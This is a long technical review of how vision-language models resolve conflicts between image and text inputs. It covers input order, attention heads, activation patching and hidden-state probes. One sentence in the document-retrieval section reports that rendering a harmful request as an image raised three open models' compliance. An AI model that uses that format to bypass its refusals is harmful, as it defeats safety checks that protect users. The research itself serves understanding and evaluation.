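Changing how images were prepared for the encoder greatly changed one model's preference, even though its weights stayed the same. When Lee and colleagues cut images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B into LLaVA-style views of 336 by 336 pixels, its gap on NQ-SWAP went from +9.71 to −37.23, close to the −34.92 of LLaVA-v1.6-7B. Resizing LLaVA's images the way Qwen does moved LLaVA's gap only to −30.91. The LLaVA-style views may have made the passage harder for Qwen to read, which would raise its uncertainty about the image, but the paper doesn't report transcription scores for the altered images.

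### Reversing the order

In the second test, the model received two passages about the same question, one as text and one as an image. The passages supported different answers, and neither answer matched the model's prior. Lee and colleagues swapped which passage appeared in which form and averaged the results, so that a more convincing passage couldn't give one modality an advantage. They also ran the passages in both orders, with the question after them. The table shows the gap for seven of the models.

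| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-SWAP, image first | NQ-SWAP, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.41 | +84.62 | +4.26 | +19.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.80 | +63.37 | +4.38 | +6.92 |
| GPT-4o | +4.40 | −19.05 | +6.89 | +4.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −19.37 | +65.61 | −11.87 | +16.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.98 | +73.82 | +33.10 | +29.51 |
| InternVL3-38B | −21.32 | +84.87 | −40.04 | +42.92 |
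| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.64 | −85.65 | −31.38 | −43.28 |

On ConflictQA, reversing the order changed the sign of the gap for eight of the 13 models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from −68.98 to +73.82 with the same passages and questions. That would be a change in Vision Ratio from about 16% to 87%. The result comes from only 135 pairs of passages, but a swing this large is unlikely to be noise.

On NQ-SWAP, the paper reports that six models change sign. The true number may be seven, because its figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image first are inconsistent. The normalised gap is +33.10, but the plain difference between the same two rates is −20.18.

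The changes on ConflictQA follow a pattern, although Lee and colleagues describe the preferred modality as essentially arbitrary. Of the eight models whose gap changed sign with input order, seven favoured whichever input came second, closer to the question, and only GPT-4o favoured whichever came first. GPT-5.4 kept a positive gap in both orders but leaned much more towards the image when the image came second. For these models, an apparent preference for images or text may largely be a preference for the most recent input.

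The gaps were also generally larger on ConflictQA than on NQ-SWAP. With the text first, the omni-modal model OmniVinci had a gap of +86.58 on ConflictQA and −0.77 on NQ-SWAP. NQ-SWAP creates a conflict by replacing the answer in an existing passage, and 97.9% of its passage pairs are identical once the answers are hidden. For ConflictQA, a language model writes the conflicting passages separately, and none of the pairs match this way. Lee and colleagues suspect that modality matters more when the two passages differ more. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions, and the filtering leaves a different number of questions for each model.

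### A practical effect in document retrieval

The form of a passage can also matter in ordinary document search. Lee and colleagues gave models 170 questions, each with a passage that answered it. That passage was either text or an image, and it appeared either alone or with nine unrelated text passages. They scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer.

Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long input, and rendering the useful passage as an image reduced this problem. When the passage was in the middle, rendering it as an image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.59 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that this could draw attention to important passages, but a system would already have to know which passages are important. The useful passage was also the only image, so the format may have helped just by making it stand out. The test doesn't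 show what happens when the distractors are images too.

The same sensitivity also affects whether models comply with harmful requests. Rendering the whole request as an image made three open models more likely to comply, by an average of 6.99 percentage points across 156 comparisons.

### Stable preference or artefact?

Lee and colleagues conclude that modality preference is "an artifact of the evaluation setup" and not a fixed property of the model. *Beyond Fixed Biases* also rejects a single fixed bias, but holds that a stable preference remains once uncertainty is taken into account.

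The results on passage order are the strongest evidence against that second view. Reversing the two passages doesn't change how sure the model is of either one alone, so the relative uncertainty stays the same. If the rest were a stable preference, most answers should stay the same too, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched sides in 60% of individual ConflictQA cases. Each order could be given its own balance point, but the balance point would then describe the model only in a particular setup.

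The preference is not entirely an artefact, because some models consistently favour one modality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had positive gaps in all six conditions (two datasets, each with a single passage and with both orders), and the two LLaVA models had negative gaps in all six. The LLaVA models almost never changed their answer when the order was reversed, and related LLaVA models also lean heavily towards text in MC². The strength of a consistent preference can still vary a lot. Claude's gap with the image first was +79.41 on one dataset and +4.26 on the other. Activation steering didn't remove the order effect, since a steering vector towards text pushed Qwen2.5-VL-7B further towards text in both orders.

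The evidence best supports a position between the two, in which a model's answer to conflicting inputs depends on how clear each input is, where each appears, and a preference for one modality that is strong and consistent in some models and weak in others. How much each factor contributes is still unclear because Lee and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty from each input alone. Running the relative-uncertainty test with the inputs in both orders could settle much of this. If the curve kept its shape and only its balance point moved, order and uncertainty would be separate influences. If the curve flattened or reversed, the uncertainty account would need substantial revision.

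### From rendered passages to photos

Lee and colleagues compared plain text with the same text rendered as an image, so only the form changed. They didn't test charts, photos or other natural images, and their results transfer to photos only in part. No caption contains everything in a photo, and recognising a colour or counting people is a different task from reading printed words. Their finding that many models follow a rendered passage slightly more readily than plain text is therefore compatible with the finding that many models follow a caption over a photo.

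The order effect seen with rendered text may also occur with photos, because both kinds of image token enter the language model in the same way. Its size with photos needs to be measured separately, since recognising a mug in a photo is a different task from reading a rendered passage. With either kind of image, a conflict test that presents the image and text in only one order can't distinguish a preference for a modality from a preference for a position.

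Street signs fall somewhere between the two. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to locate photos on a map. They edited the signs in 5,111 scenes and changed as little else as possible. When the signs pointed to the wrong place, the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. All 20 models' guesses moved towards the false location on average, but only 6.5% to 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of it.

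The wrong signs therefore made the guesses worse far more often than they fully determined them. Compared with photos whose sign text had been removed, misleading signs added 1,577 km to the average error, but unrelated text not tied to any particular location still added 959 km. Signs compatible with the true location reduced the error by 379 km. Li and colleagues can show these partial shifts because they can measure distance on a map. But both sources of evidence in their test are in the image, so the test isn't a modality conflict as defined here.

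### Later frontier models

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in these tests, which use separate, conflicting images and texts. A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no such tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The closest evidence comes from *ChemArgus* (2026), which gives models chemistry problems with either the original figure or a written description of it. On whole problems, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 scored 6.5 to 7.7 percentage points lower with the figure than with the description, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher with the figure. The difference also depended on the task within a single model, since Claude Opus 5 scored 3.2 points higher with the figure on individual steps.

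*ChemArgus* attributes the differences to how well each model reads images. They may also arise because the person who wrote the description had already picked out what matters in the figure. The results show that the form of the evidence still affects recent models, but they don't show which form the models would follow in a conflict, because the figure and the description agree.

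## Attention heads that push the answer towards image or text

Blurring a photo or reversing the order of the inputs can change a model's answer, but such tests don't identify the parts of the model that produce it. The simplest explanation for a model's preference is that its attention heads give more weight to one input than to the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MC². They averaged the attention weights over the tokens of both inputs and calculated the image's share, which they call the Attention Ratio. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which leans towards the image, with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which leans towards text, and reported that the Attention Ratio follows the same trend as the Vision Ratio. They concluded that uneven attention contributes to the preference.

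Two models are limited evidence for such a conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL's training could have increased both its attention to images and its preference for them, without the first causing the second. Such a ratio also depends on whether researchers average the weights per token or add them up. In the earlier example, one head gave the caption's word "blue" 7.4 times the weight of each of the 40 image tokens covering the mug. Among these tokens, the image gets 12% of the attention using averages and 84% using sums.

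### Why attention weights can mislead

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) reports that text received over 90% of the attention, even when there were more image tokens than text tokens. The researchers found a similar pattern when they replaced the image with pure noise or left it out. Most of the attention went to special tokens that carry no useful information, rather than to the image or the question. So a large share of attention on text doesn't show that a model is using the caption.

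Even a head that attends to the caption's words may be using information from the photo. If the photo comes first, earlier layers may already have moved some of its content into the hidden states of the caption tokens, so a later head can read the mug's real colour from a text token. Attention weights also don't show what the value vectors contain.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* shows that heads can strongly affect the answer without shifting their attention. It looked for the heads that switch a model between its answers to the "here" and "usually" questions about a recoloured object. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the image's share of these heads' attention was about 0.19 to 0.24 higher for "here" than for "usually". In PaliGemma, the heads kept between 50% and 90% of their attention on the image for both questions, with almost no average shift. Yet switching off the main group of these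 heads changed most of PaliGemma's "usually" answers to the colour in the image. The heads' output must therefore have differed between the two questions because of what they took from the tokens.

### Are image keys in the wrong place?

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Text Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose that if a model neglects image tokens, the cause is the geometry of its attention keys. The language model learned to make queries and keys from text alone, before developers attached a projector that feeds it images. Zheng and colleagues argue that image keys therefore lie outside the region that text keys occupy. Queries trained to match text keys would then give image keys lower attention scores.

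To test this, they extracted keys from nine layers in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B while the models answered benchmark questions. They measured the distance between image keys and text keys by maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the distributions diverge. The distance averaged 0.408. For comparison, two random halves of the image keys differed by 0.012 on average, and two halves of the text keys by 0.053. In LLaVA, the distance between image and text keys was largest in the third layer, at up to 1.054, and had fallen to about 0.2 by the last.

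Text keys and image keys are clearly separate, at least in the early layers, but this doesn't necessarily give the image keys lower scores. Suppose text keys lie near (1, 0) and image keys near (0, 3). A query of (1, 1) has a dot product of about 1 with the text keys and 3 with the image keys, so it favours the image. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure the scores between queries and keys, nor did they move the image keys closer to the text keys to see whether the answers changed.

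Their results for Qwen2.5-VL also complicate the argument. In the last three layers they measured, the model's image keys differed from its text keys less than two random halves of the text keys differed from each other, although a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, still showed a gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also leans towards the image in MC², even though its image and text keys are far apart in the early layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a wider gap and a much lower Vision Ratio, as the argument would predict, but the two models differ in many other ways. Key geometry may explain why some heads neglect images, but nobody has yet shown that it makes models follow text.

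### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching is a more direct test. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, applied it to the false-premise questions from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. Suppose a photo shows a dog and the question assumes that the animal is a cat. The procedure has four steps:

1. In the conflict run, the model receives the photo and the question with the false premise.
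2. In the clean run, it receives the same photo and a version of the question without the premise. The researchers save each head's activation.
3. They repeat the conflict run, but replace the activation of one head with the one they saved from the clean run.
4. They measure how much this changes the model's leaning towards the false answer.

They define that leaning as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(y_h \mid x) - \log p(y_f \mid x)$$

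where $y_h$ is the answer that fits the false premise ("cat") and $y_f$ is the one that fits the photo ("dog"). This is the margin Δ from earlier with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the model favours "cat". The importance of head *i* in layer *l* is the average drop in this value over 256 examples:

$$\bar{I}_{l,i} = \text{mean}\left[\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{conflict}}) - \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{patched}})\right]$$

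Suppose the conflict run gives a value of 1.2. If patching one head lowers it to 0.9, that head scores +0.3 on this example, which means its original activation was pushing the model towards "cat". If patching another head raises the value to 1.6, that head scores −0.4, which means it was pushing the model away from "cat". Heads with a positive average score are called "driving" heads, and those with a negative average are called "resisting" heads. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the names describe only the effect on the answer. A resisting head doesn't necessarily carry information from the image.

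Both kinds of head appeared in all five models tested, which have seven or eight billion parameters and come from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA and InternVL families. The heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers. On average, the total driving score was 1.51 times the total resisting score. The resisting effect was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2% of it, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving effect.

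In a model that matched these averages exactly, the five strongest resisting heads would have a combined score of about 0.27 times the resisting total, compared with about 0.21 times that total for the five strongest driving heads. The false premise's advantage would come from many weaker heads. But adding the scores assumes that the heads' effects are additive, and they may not be, because later heads work with the output of earlier ones.

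### Removing the heads

Jiang and colleagues therefore removed whole groups of heads by setting their output to zero. They then counted how often the models' answers to 500 new questions followed the false premise. In all five models, removing the driving heads lowered this rate and removing the resisting heads raised it. When they removed 30 of each, the rate was between those two levels, and often close to or above the original. That fits the finding that a few resisting heads have large effects.

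Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed the rate, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result. The control isn't perfect, because the random heads came from anywhere in the model while the driving heads cluster in its middle and deep layers.

The researchers selected the driving heads using questions about objects, but removing them also helped with false premises about attributes and relationships. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the removal reduced the rate of following the premise from 44.4% to 22.4% for object questions and from 65.4% to 33.0% for attribute questions. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the rate for object questions fell from 28.8% to 22.5%. LLaVA-7B still followed the premise in 66.1% of object questions with 64 heads removed. Either premise-following has other causes as well, or the researchers found only some of the driving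 heads.

### Switching heads off only when there is a conflict

Driving heads may also help the model answer questions that contain no mistake, so Jiang and colleagues designed MACI (Modality-conflict-Aware Causal Intervention) to remove them only when it detects a conflict. MACI averages the activations of 40 resisting heads at the last input token and passes the result to a linear probe. If the probe's conflict score exceeds a threshold, MACI sets the driving heads to zero. The probe works well on object questions, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random question with a conflict a higher score than a random clean question, so 0.5 is chance.

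The table shows the results without and with MACI. A language model judged the answers and also rated their quality from 0 to 4.

| Model | Follows false premise (%) | Correct on clean questions (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83 → 24.10 | 78.18 → 77.73 | 2.96 → 2.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51 → 26.39 | 74.68 → 74.60 | 2.94 → 2.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39 → 26.24 | 71.85 → 69.95 | 2.70 → 2.63 |
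| InternVL3-8B | 69.03 → 46.83 | 73.46 → 68.80 | 2.67 → 2.47 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35 → 67.58 | 63.39 → 56.90 | 2.52 → 2.44 |

MACI reduced premise-following in every model, and reduced it more than the four decoding methods the researchers compared it with. The gains were small for the two Qwen models, which followed the premise least to begin with. InternVL3 and LLaVA-7B had large gains but lost 4.7 and 6.5 points of accuracy on clean questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector may sometimes fire by mistake, or that the driving heads in these models also have other functions.

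Answer quality didn't improve in any model, which is a bad sign for a method meant to correct mistakes. The first column measures only whether an answer follows the premise, so a model that stops answering "cat" could answer "rabbit" and still get credit.

With a second language model as the judge, premise-following still fell in all five models, though by only 2.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The accuracy loss rose to 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL and 3.0 points for LLaVA-NeXT. On a separate set of questions with a wrong object substituted into the text, MACI reduced premise-following by an average of 7.9 points without retraining the probe, but LLaVA-7B still followed the wrong object 95.8% of the time.

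MACI also relies on the image being right. It detects conflicts between the question and the photo, but cannot determine which one the user wants the model to follow. If the user wants to know what colour the seller advertised, always suppressing the text would move the answer away from the target modality, which here is the text. Jiang and colleagues leave misleading images to future work.

### Heads that copy a number from the prompt

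Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, got a much larger effect by removing far fewer heads. They showed models a photo of, for example, three waterlilies and asked for a description of "the four waterlilies". They used only photos whose objects the model could count correctly when asked directly. Models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but above four they increasingly gave the prompt's number instead, in up to 80–90% of cases. The models were also less sure of the true count in photos with more objects, which fits the uncertainty account in the previous section.

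The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and recorded how often the model switched to the true number. They then removed the heads that had caused the most switches, taking out three together in Qwen2-VL-7B and ten together in each of LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that repeated the false number and the percentage that gave the true one.

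| Model | False number: before → after | False number: random heads removed | True number: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.58 → 1.42 | 37.80 | 45.68 → 77.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.51 → 3.22 | 54.60 | 37.70 → 70.66 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.10 → 10.19 | 58.30 | 30.54 → 70.90 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, which makes this a stricter control than the one Jiang and colleagues used. With the selected heads removed, the models mostly gave the right number instead of repeating the false one, and they could still count when asked directly. Their scores on general visual tests changed by less than two points. Removing the same heads also made the models less likely to repeat a false colour from the prompt.

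Many of these heads are in the first layer of the language model, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL. These two models have different vision encoders but are built on the same language model, Qwen2. They share five of their top ten heads, including the top two in the same order. The heads therefore probably come from the language model rather than from training on images.

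Jiang and colleagues found their driving heads in much deeper layers. Both results could be right if early heads pass on the number in the prompt and later heads carry it to the answer. The tasks also differ, and repeating the word "four" may need less processing than accepting that a dog is a cat. Nobody has traced a single false premise through both groups of heads in one model.

### When the image conflicts with memory

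In these experiments, the false answer comes from the prompt. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies images that contradict what a model knows from training. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". With the sentence alone, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gives "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding the image lowers "moon" to 17% and brings "sun" to 26%. Across 436 such examples, the image reduces the share of answers that fit common sense to 27%.

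Ortu and colleagues call the common-sense answer "factual" and the one in the image "counterfactual". They applied the logit lens to each head's output to see which answer it favoured, and picked the 20 heads that most strongly favoured each answer. Most of these heads are in the final layers. The counterfactual heads gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the factual heads and 22% for the average head.

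The researchers then changed the attention weights of both groups at the last token. Weakening the counterfactual heads' attention to the image while strengthening the factual heads' attention to the text raised the share of common-sense answers in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to 74%. Doing the opposite lowered it to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the heads influence the answer, but because both groups were changed together, it doesn't show how much each group contributes.

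The researchers also checked whether the counterfactual heads are needed for vision in general. Suppressing these heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a photo, while removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. The heads seem to matter mainly when the image contradicts common sense. Their attention also locates the part of the image that leads to the counterfactual answer. When the researchers blanked out the patches these heads attended to most, common-sense answers rose to about 80%, while blanking out random patches changed little.

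### Seeing as the default

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses patching to examine a similar conflict in five models, using 467 recoloured objects. When asked what colour an object "usually" is, the models were right 92% to 96% of the time if the photo showed the normal colour. With the recoloured photo, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time, because they tended to report the colour in the photo.

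To find out how models sometimes avoid this mistake, the researchers kept only the objects for which a model answered both the "here" and the "usually" question correctly, which left 73 to 212 objects per model. They patched each head's output from one question into the other, in both directions. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. The researchers then switched off the "promoting" heads, whose patched output had moved the answer towards that of the source question. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to the "here" question. They conclude that a model reports what it sees by default and needs a small set of heads to answer from memory.

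Only a few of these heads write the answer's colour directly into the hidden state, and those few are all in late layers. Most of the others influence the answer but show almost no trace of the colour under the logit lens. Ortu and colleagues selected their heads with the logit lens, so they could have missed heads like these.

The sharp contrast between the two questions partly reflects how the researchers chose the heads. They compared two questions about the same image, which picks out heads that respond to the wording. As a check, they kept the question fixed and compared the normal photo with the recoloured one. Removing the promoting heads they found this way changed the most "here" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, at 40.6%. It changed only 1.4% of that model's "usually" answers, which is the opposite of the main result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT showed the same reversal, but the two PaliGemma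 models didn't.

In some models, then, answering from the image relies on particular heads. Visual answers are still harder to disrupt than answers from memory. Removing the main group of heads changed answers from memory much more often than removing any tested group changed visual answers. The colour in the photo may reach the answer through many heads at once, so enough remain to carry it when a few are removed.

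### Why vision can be the default when text dominates

The finding that vision is the default is compatible with the finding that most models in MC² follow text, because a model could favour text in the prompt over an image and still favour the image over its prior. The image competes with a passage in the prompt in MC², and with the model's prior in the tests with recoloured objects.

In MC², LLaVA-NeXT-7B nearly always follows the passage over the photo. Yet when asked what colour an object usually is, its accuracy falls from 94.7% with a normal photo to 21.7% with a recoloured one, mostly because it reports the colour in the photo. The two tests may have used versions of the model with different underlying language models. In these tests, the model prefers the photo to its own knowledge of an object's usual colour, but prefers text to the photo when the input contains both.

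This ranking isn't universal, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B leans towards the image in MC². Text in the prompt doesn't always override the image either. When a question includes the word "usually", the model should ignore the colour in the photo, but models often fail to do so. A caption that supplies an answer seems to influence models more than a question that only indicates where the answer should come from.

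The difference matters when editing heads to change a model's preference. Removing driving heads may help a model reject a false caption, but removing the heads that let it answer from memory would make it call bananas blue when asked what colour they usually are. It is still unclear whether these are different heads. Jiang and colleagues and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* both examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but neither compared its heads with the other's. Someone could remove each group in turn and test the model on both kinds of conflict.

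## How image evidence is encoded and then overruled

Suppose a VLM receives a photo of a blue banana and answers that it is yellow. Either the blue never reached the language model in a usable form, or it did and the model answered from its prior anyway. In the first case, the model needs a better vision encoder or a sharper photo, because changing its attention heads can't restore the missing colour information. Steering might work in the second case.

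Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that when a vision-language model's answer contradicts the image, the model has encoded the image evidence but overruled it (arbitration failure), rather than failed to perceive it (perceptual blindness). They tested ten models on the 493 recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact and on 727 examples with reversed sizes. In the seven smaller models, the object's usual colour prevailed over the colour in the photo in only about one case in six. Ortu and colleagues also found that prior knowledge usually loses to the image, with Gemma 3 giving the common-sense answer in 24% of cases where the image contradicted common sense.

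### Where the photo's colour overtakes the prior

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and compared the logits of the photo's colour and the usual colour. A colour word can match several vocabulary entries, such as "blue" and "Blue", so they used the highest logit among six variants. They define the crossover as the first layer at which the logit of the photo's colour becomes higher than that of the usual colour and stays higher. The table shows how far through the network the crossover occurs on average, and how often the photo's colour still has the higher logit at the last layer.

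| Model | Average crossover (% of layers) | Photo's colour ahead at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36 | 91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40 | 82 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 42 | 91 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 96 |
| BLIP-2 | 62 | 92 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 58 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 75 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37 | 87 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 52 | 91 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 96 |

An early crossover doesn't guarantee a reliable model. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross over at similar depths, but the photo's colour ends up ahead far more often, and by a wider margin, in LLaVA-OneVision. The larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL cross over earlier and do better than the smaller ones. The larger LLaVA-v1.5 crosses over later than the smaller one and does equally well.

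The colour results hold up fairly well when the question is reworded. Across eight phrasings, three of the models favoured the same colour as with the original wording 93.9% of the time on average. The size results are much less stable. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, agreement fell to about chance, which suggests that the models were partly reacting to keywords.

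These logits also don't always match what the model writes. InternVL2-8B's final logits favour the photo's colour in 58% of cases, but in a later trial on 293 of the same colour images, its accuracy before any steering was 83.6%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures are 75% and 88.4%. A model may begin its answer with "The" and reach the colour a few words later, when the logits have changed. The model might therefore have written the right colour in some of the cases that the paper treats as failures.

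### Is the colour weaker when the answer is wrong?

If perceptual blindness explains the wrong answers, the model's hidden states should contain less information about the colour in those cases. Each recoloured photo has an original, so the researchers ran the model on both and measured the distance between the hidden states:

$$D = \lVert h_{\text{blue}} - h_{\text{yellow}} \rVert_2$$

A distance of zero would mean that recolouring the banana had not changed the hidden states. The main comparison comes from three-quarters of the way to the crossover, before the photo's colour has taken the lead.

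Across the ten models, the average distance when the photo's colour finished ahead was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average when the usual colour finished ahead. Six models showed no statistically significant difference. In three of the other four, the distance was larger when the usual colour finished ahead, the opposite of what the blindness explanation predicts. Only LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with a ratio of 1.20, fitted that explanation.

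Linear probes gave similar results. A tenth of the way through the network, their AUROC was already between 0.865 and 1.000 in the seven smaller models, and by the middle it was at least 0.987. The probes were also about equally confident whichever colour the model ended up favouring, with average differences below 0.03. However, they may have learned in part to recognise that a photo had been altered, without identifying the new colour. The paper's limitations section recommends probes trained on specific attribute labels as a more targeted test.

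Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the seven smaller models with each other. A model's success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the gap between the two colours' final logits, but only 0.198 with encoding strength, measured by the distance described above. They conclude that the final gap determines success and encoding doesn't. But the first correlation is nearly circular. A case counts as a success when the photo's colour has the higher final logit, so a model with a larger average gap will almost automatically succeed more often.

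The second correlation is also hard to interpret, because hidden states have different scales in different models. The average distance ranged from 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT to 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus, but a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that a model encodes colour better. Comparisons within each model avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that wrong answers don't generally come from missing colour information.

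### Redrawing the photo from hidden states

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct photos from a VLM's hidden states, a test that is harder to pass by picking up an irrelevant feature.

Researchers trained a small network and an image generator to turn the hidden states of a VLM's image tokens, taken after the last layer, back into pictures. They left the VLM unchanged and trained this system only on ordinary photos. They then gave the VLM photos altered to show animals with the wrong number of legs, such as a horse with five. If the redrawn horse also has five legs, the extra leg almost certainly comes from the VLM's hidden states, because the generator learned from normal animals.

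Two people examined the redrawn pictures and found the altered number of legs in 93.4% of them for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. Yet these three models scored close to zero when asked about the same set of photos. In tests with 50 images for each attribute, altered colours survived in 94% to 98% of the redrawn pictures and altered sizes in 92% to 98%, but fine texture survived less well.

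The model doesn't use the image tokens' outputs from the last layer, so the information in them can't directly affect the answer. But that information must have passed through earlier layers, where the question and answer tokens could have used it.

The test shows that the information is present, but not that the model has worked out the number of legs, because the test produces a picture and a person does the counting. A model could preserve all five legs in its image tokens without representing that there are five. This matters less for colour, because blue takes little further work to identify once the tokens preserve it.

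Li and colleagues also built WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 altered images, to test whether models can use or ignore an image on request. Each model answers the same question twice, once told to consider only the image and once told to ignore it. It gets credit only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the competing one both times. Six models averaged 14.7%. When the researchers replaced each image with a sentence stating the same unusual fact, the average rose to 43.4%.

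Almost all of this difference came from the instruction to follow the evidence. Given that instruction, the models followed the sentence in 73.9% of cases but the image in only 45.7%. When told to ignore the evidence, they did so about equally often for the sentence (69.5%) and the image (68.9%). The comparison favours text because the sentence gives the answer outright, while the image may require counting or reading a balance scale. Li and colleagues therefore treat the text score as an upper bound, and some of the gap could reflect failed reasoning about the image.

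The models leaned towards their prior on counts, weights and questions such as what surrounds the Eiffel Tower, but towards the image on colour and size. A blue banana is therefore a relatively easy test of whether a model can override its prior.

### What patching with a yellow banana can show

Evidence that the colour is encoded doesn't show how the model chooses its answer, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues investigated this by patching nine models, using 100 colour images for each. They saved the hidden states from a run with the yellow banana and inserted them at the same layer while the model processed the blue one. Replacing the hidden states of every token changed the answer from the photo's colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Replacing only the last token's hidden state changed it in 0% to 1%. They conclude that the patched layer causally affects the decision between image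 and prior.

The problem with this inference is that the donor photo shows a yellow banana, so the patch replaces blue with yellow in the hidden states. A model that had no prior and always reported the color encoded in its hidden states would also change its answer from "blue" to "yellow".

In fact, the result of replacing every token is almost guaranteed. In these models, each layer works only with the hidden states it receives from the layer below. If $F$ stands for all the layers above the patched one, and the input has $T$ tokens, then

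$$F\!\left(h_1^{\text{yellow}}, \ldots, h_T^{\text{yellow}}\right) = \text{logits for the yellow banana}$$

whichever photo the run started with. The first word of the patched answer must therefore be the one the model would give if it had simply received the yellow banana. The same would be true at any other layer, so the experiment can't show that layers near the crossover have a special role.

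The researchers also found no cases in which patching moved an answer from the usual colour to the photo's. They interpret this as evidence that the causal effect runs in one direction. But the donor contained no blue, so nothing in it could have moved the answer towards "blue".

Patching only some of the tokens is more informative because the patched run combines information from both photos. In the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, replacing only the image tokens flipped almost as many answers as replacing all the tokens. At the patched layer, these models' answers still depended mainly on colour information that later layers had yet to read from the image tokens. Replacing the last token did so little because the later layers could read "blue" from the image tokens again.

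In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the image tokens flipped only 70% as many answers as replacing everything, which suggests that some of the colour information had already moved into text tokens. Replacing text tokens alone flipped 0% to 2% of answers across the nine models, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that text tokens provide no causal information about the choice. However, a patch can also have no effect because the same information is available elsewhere. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the image with noise or a black picture and restored the text tokens' hidden states from the normal run at every layer. Qwen3-VL-4B then answered correctly in at least 81% of cases with natural images, including on tasks where ordinary patching of text tokens had shown almost no effect. Some of this recovery would be automatic if the restored tokens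 included the last one, whose final hidden state determines the answer.

### Keeping the banana blue

A better test of how the model chooses would use the same blue banana in both runs and change only which source the model should follow. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* does this with its "here" and "usually" questions, and Li and colleagues with their two instructions.

The original models' answers rarely satisfied both instructions, so Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 1,136 examples, which raised the average score from 14.7% to 52.7%. They then took the attention output at the last token, over a band of neighbouring layers, from a run with one instruction and inserted it into a run with the other. This raised the probability of the answer that the first run's instruction called for, whichever of the two instructions that was. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the band used to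 move the answer towards the prior was layers 13 to 18 of 32.

The photo was the same in both runs, so the patch couldn't have worked by supplying a different colour. The result also shows that patching the last token can work in VLMs, contrary to Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' general conclusion. Whether it works depends on what the researchers want to transfer and at which layers. An instruction to ignore the photo may already be present at the last token when the colour is not.

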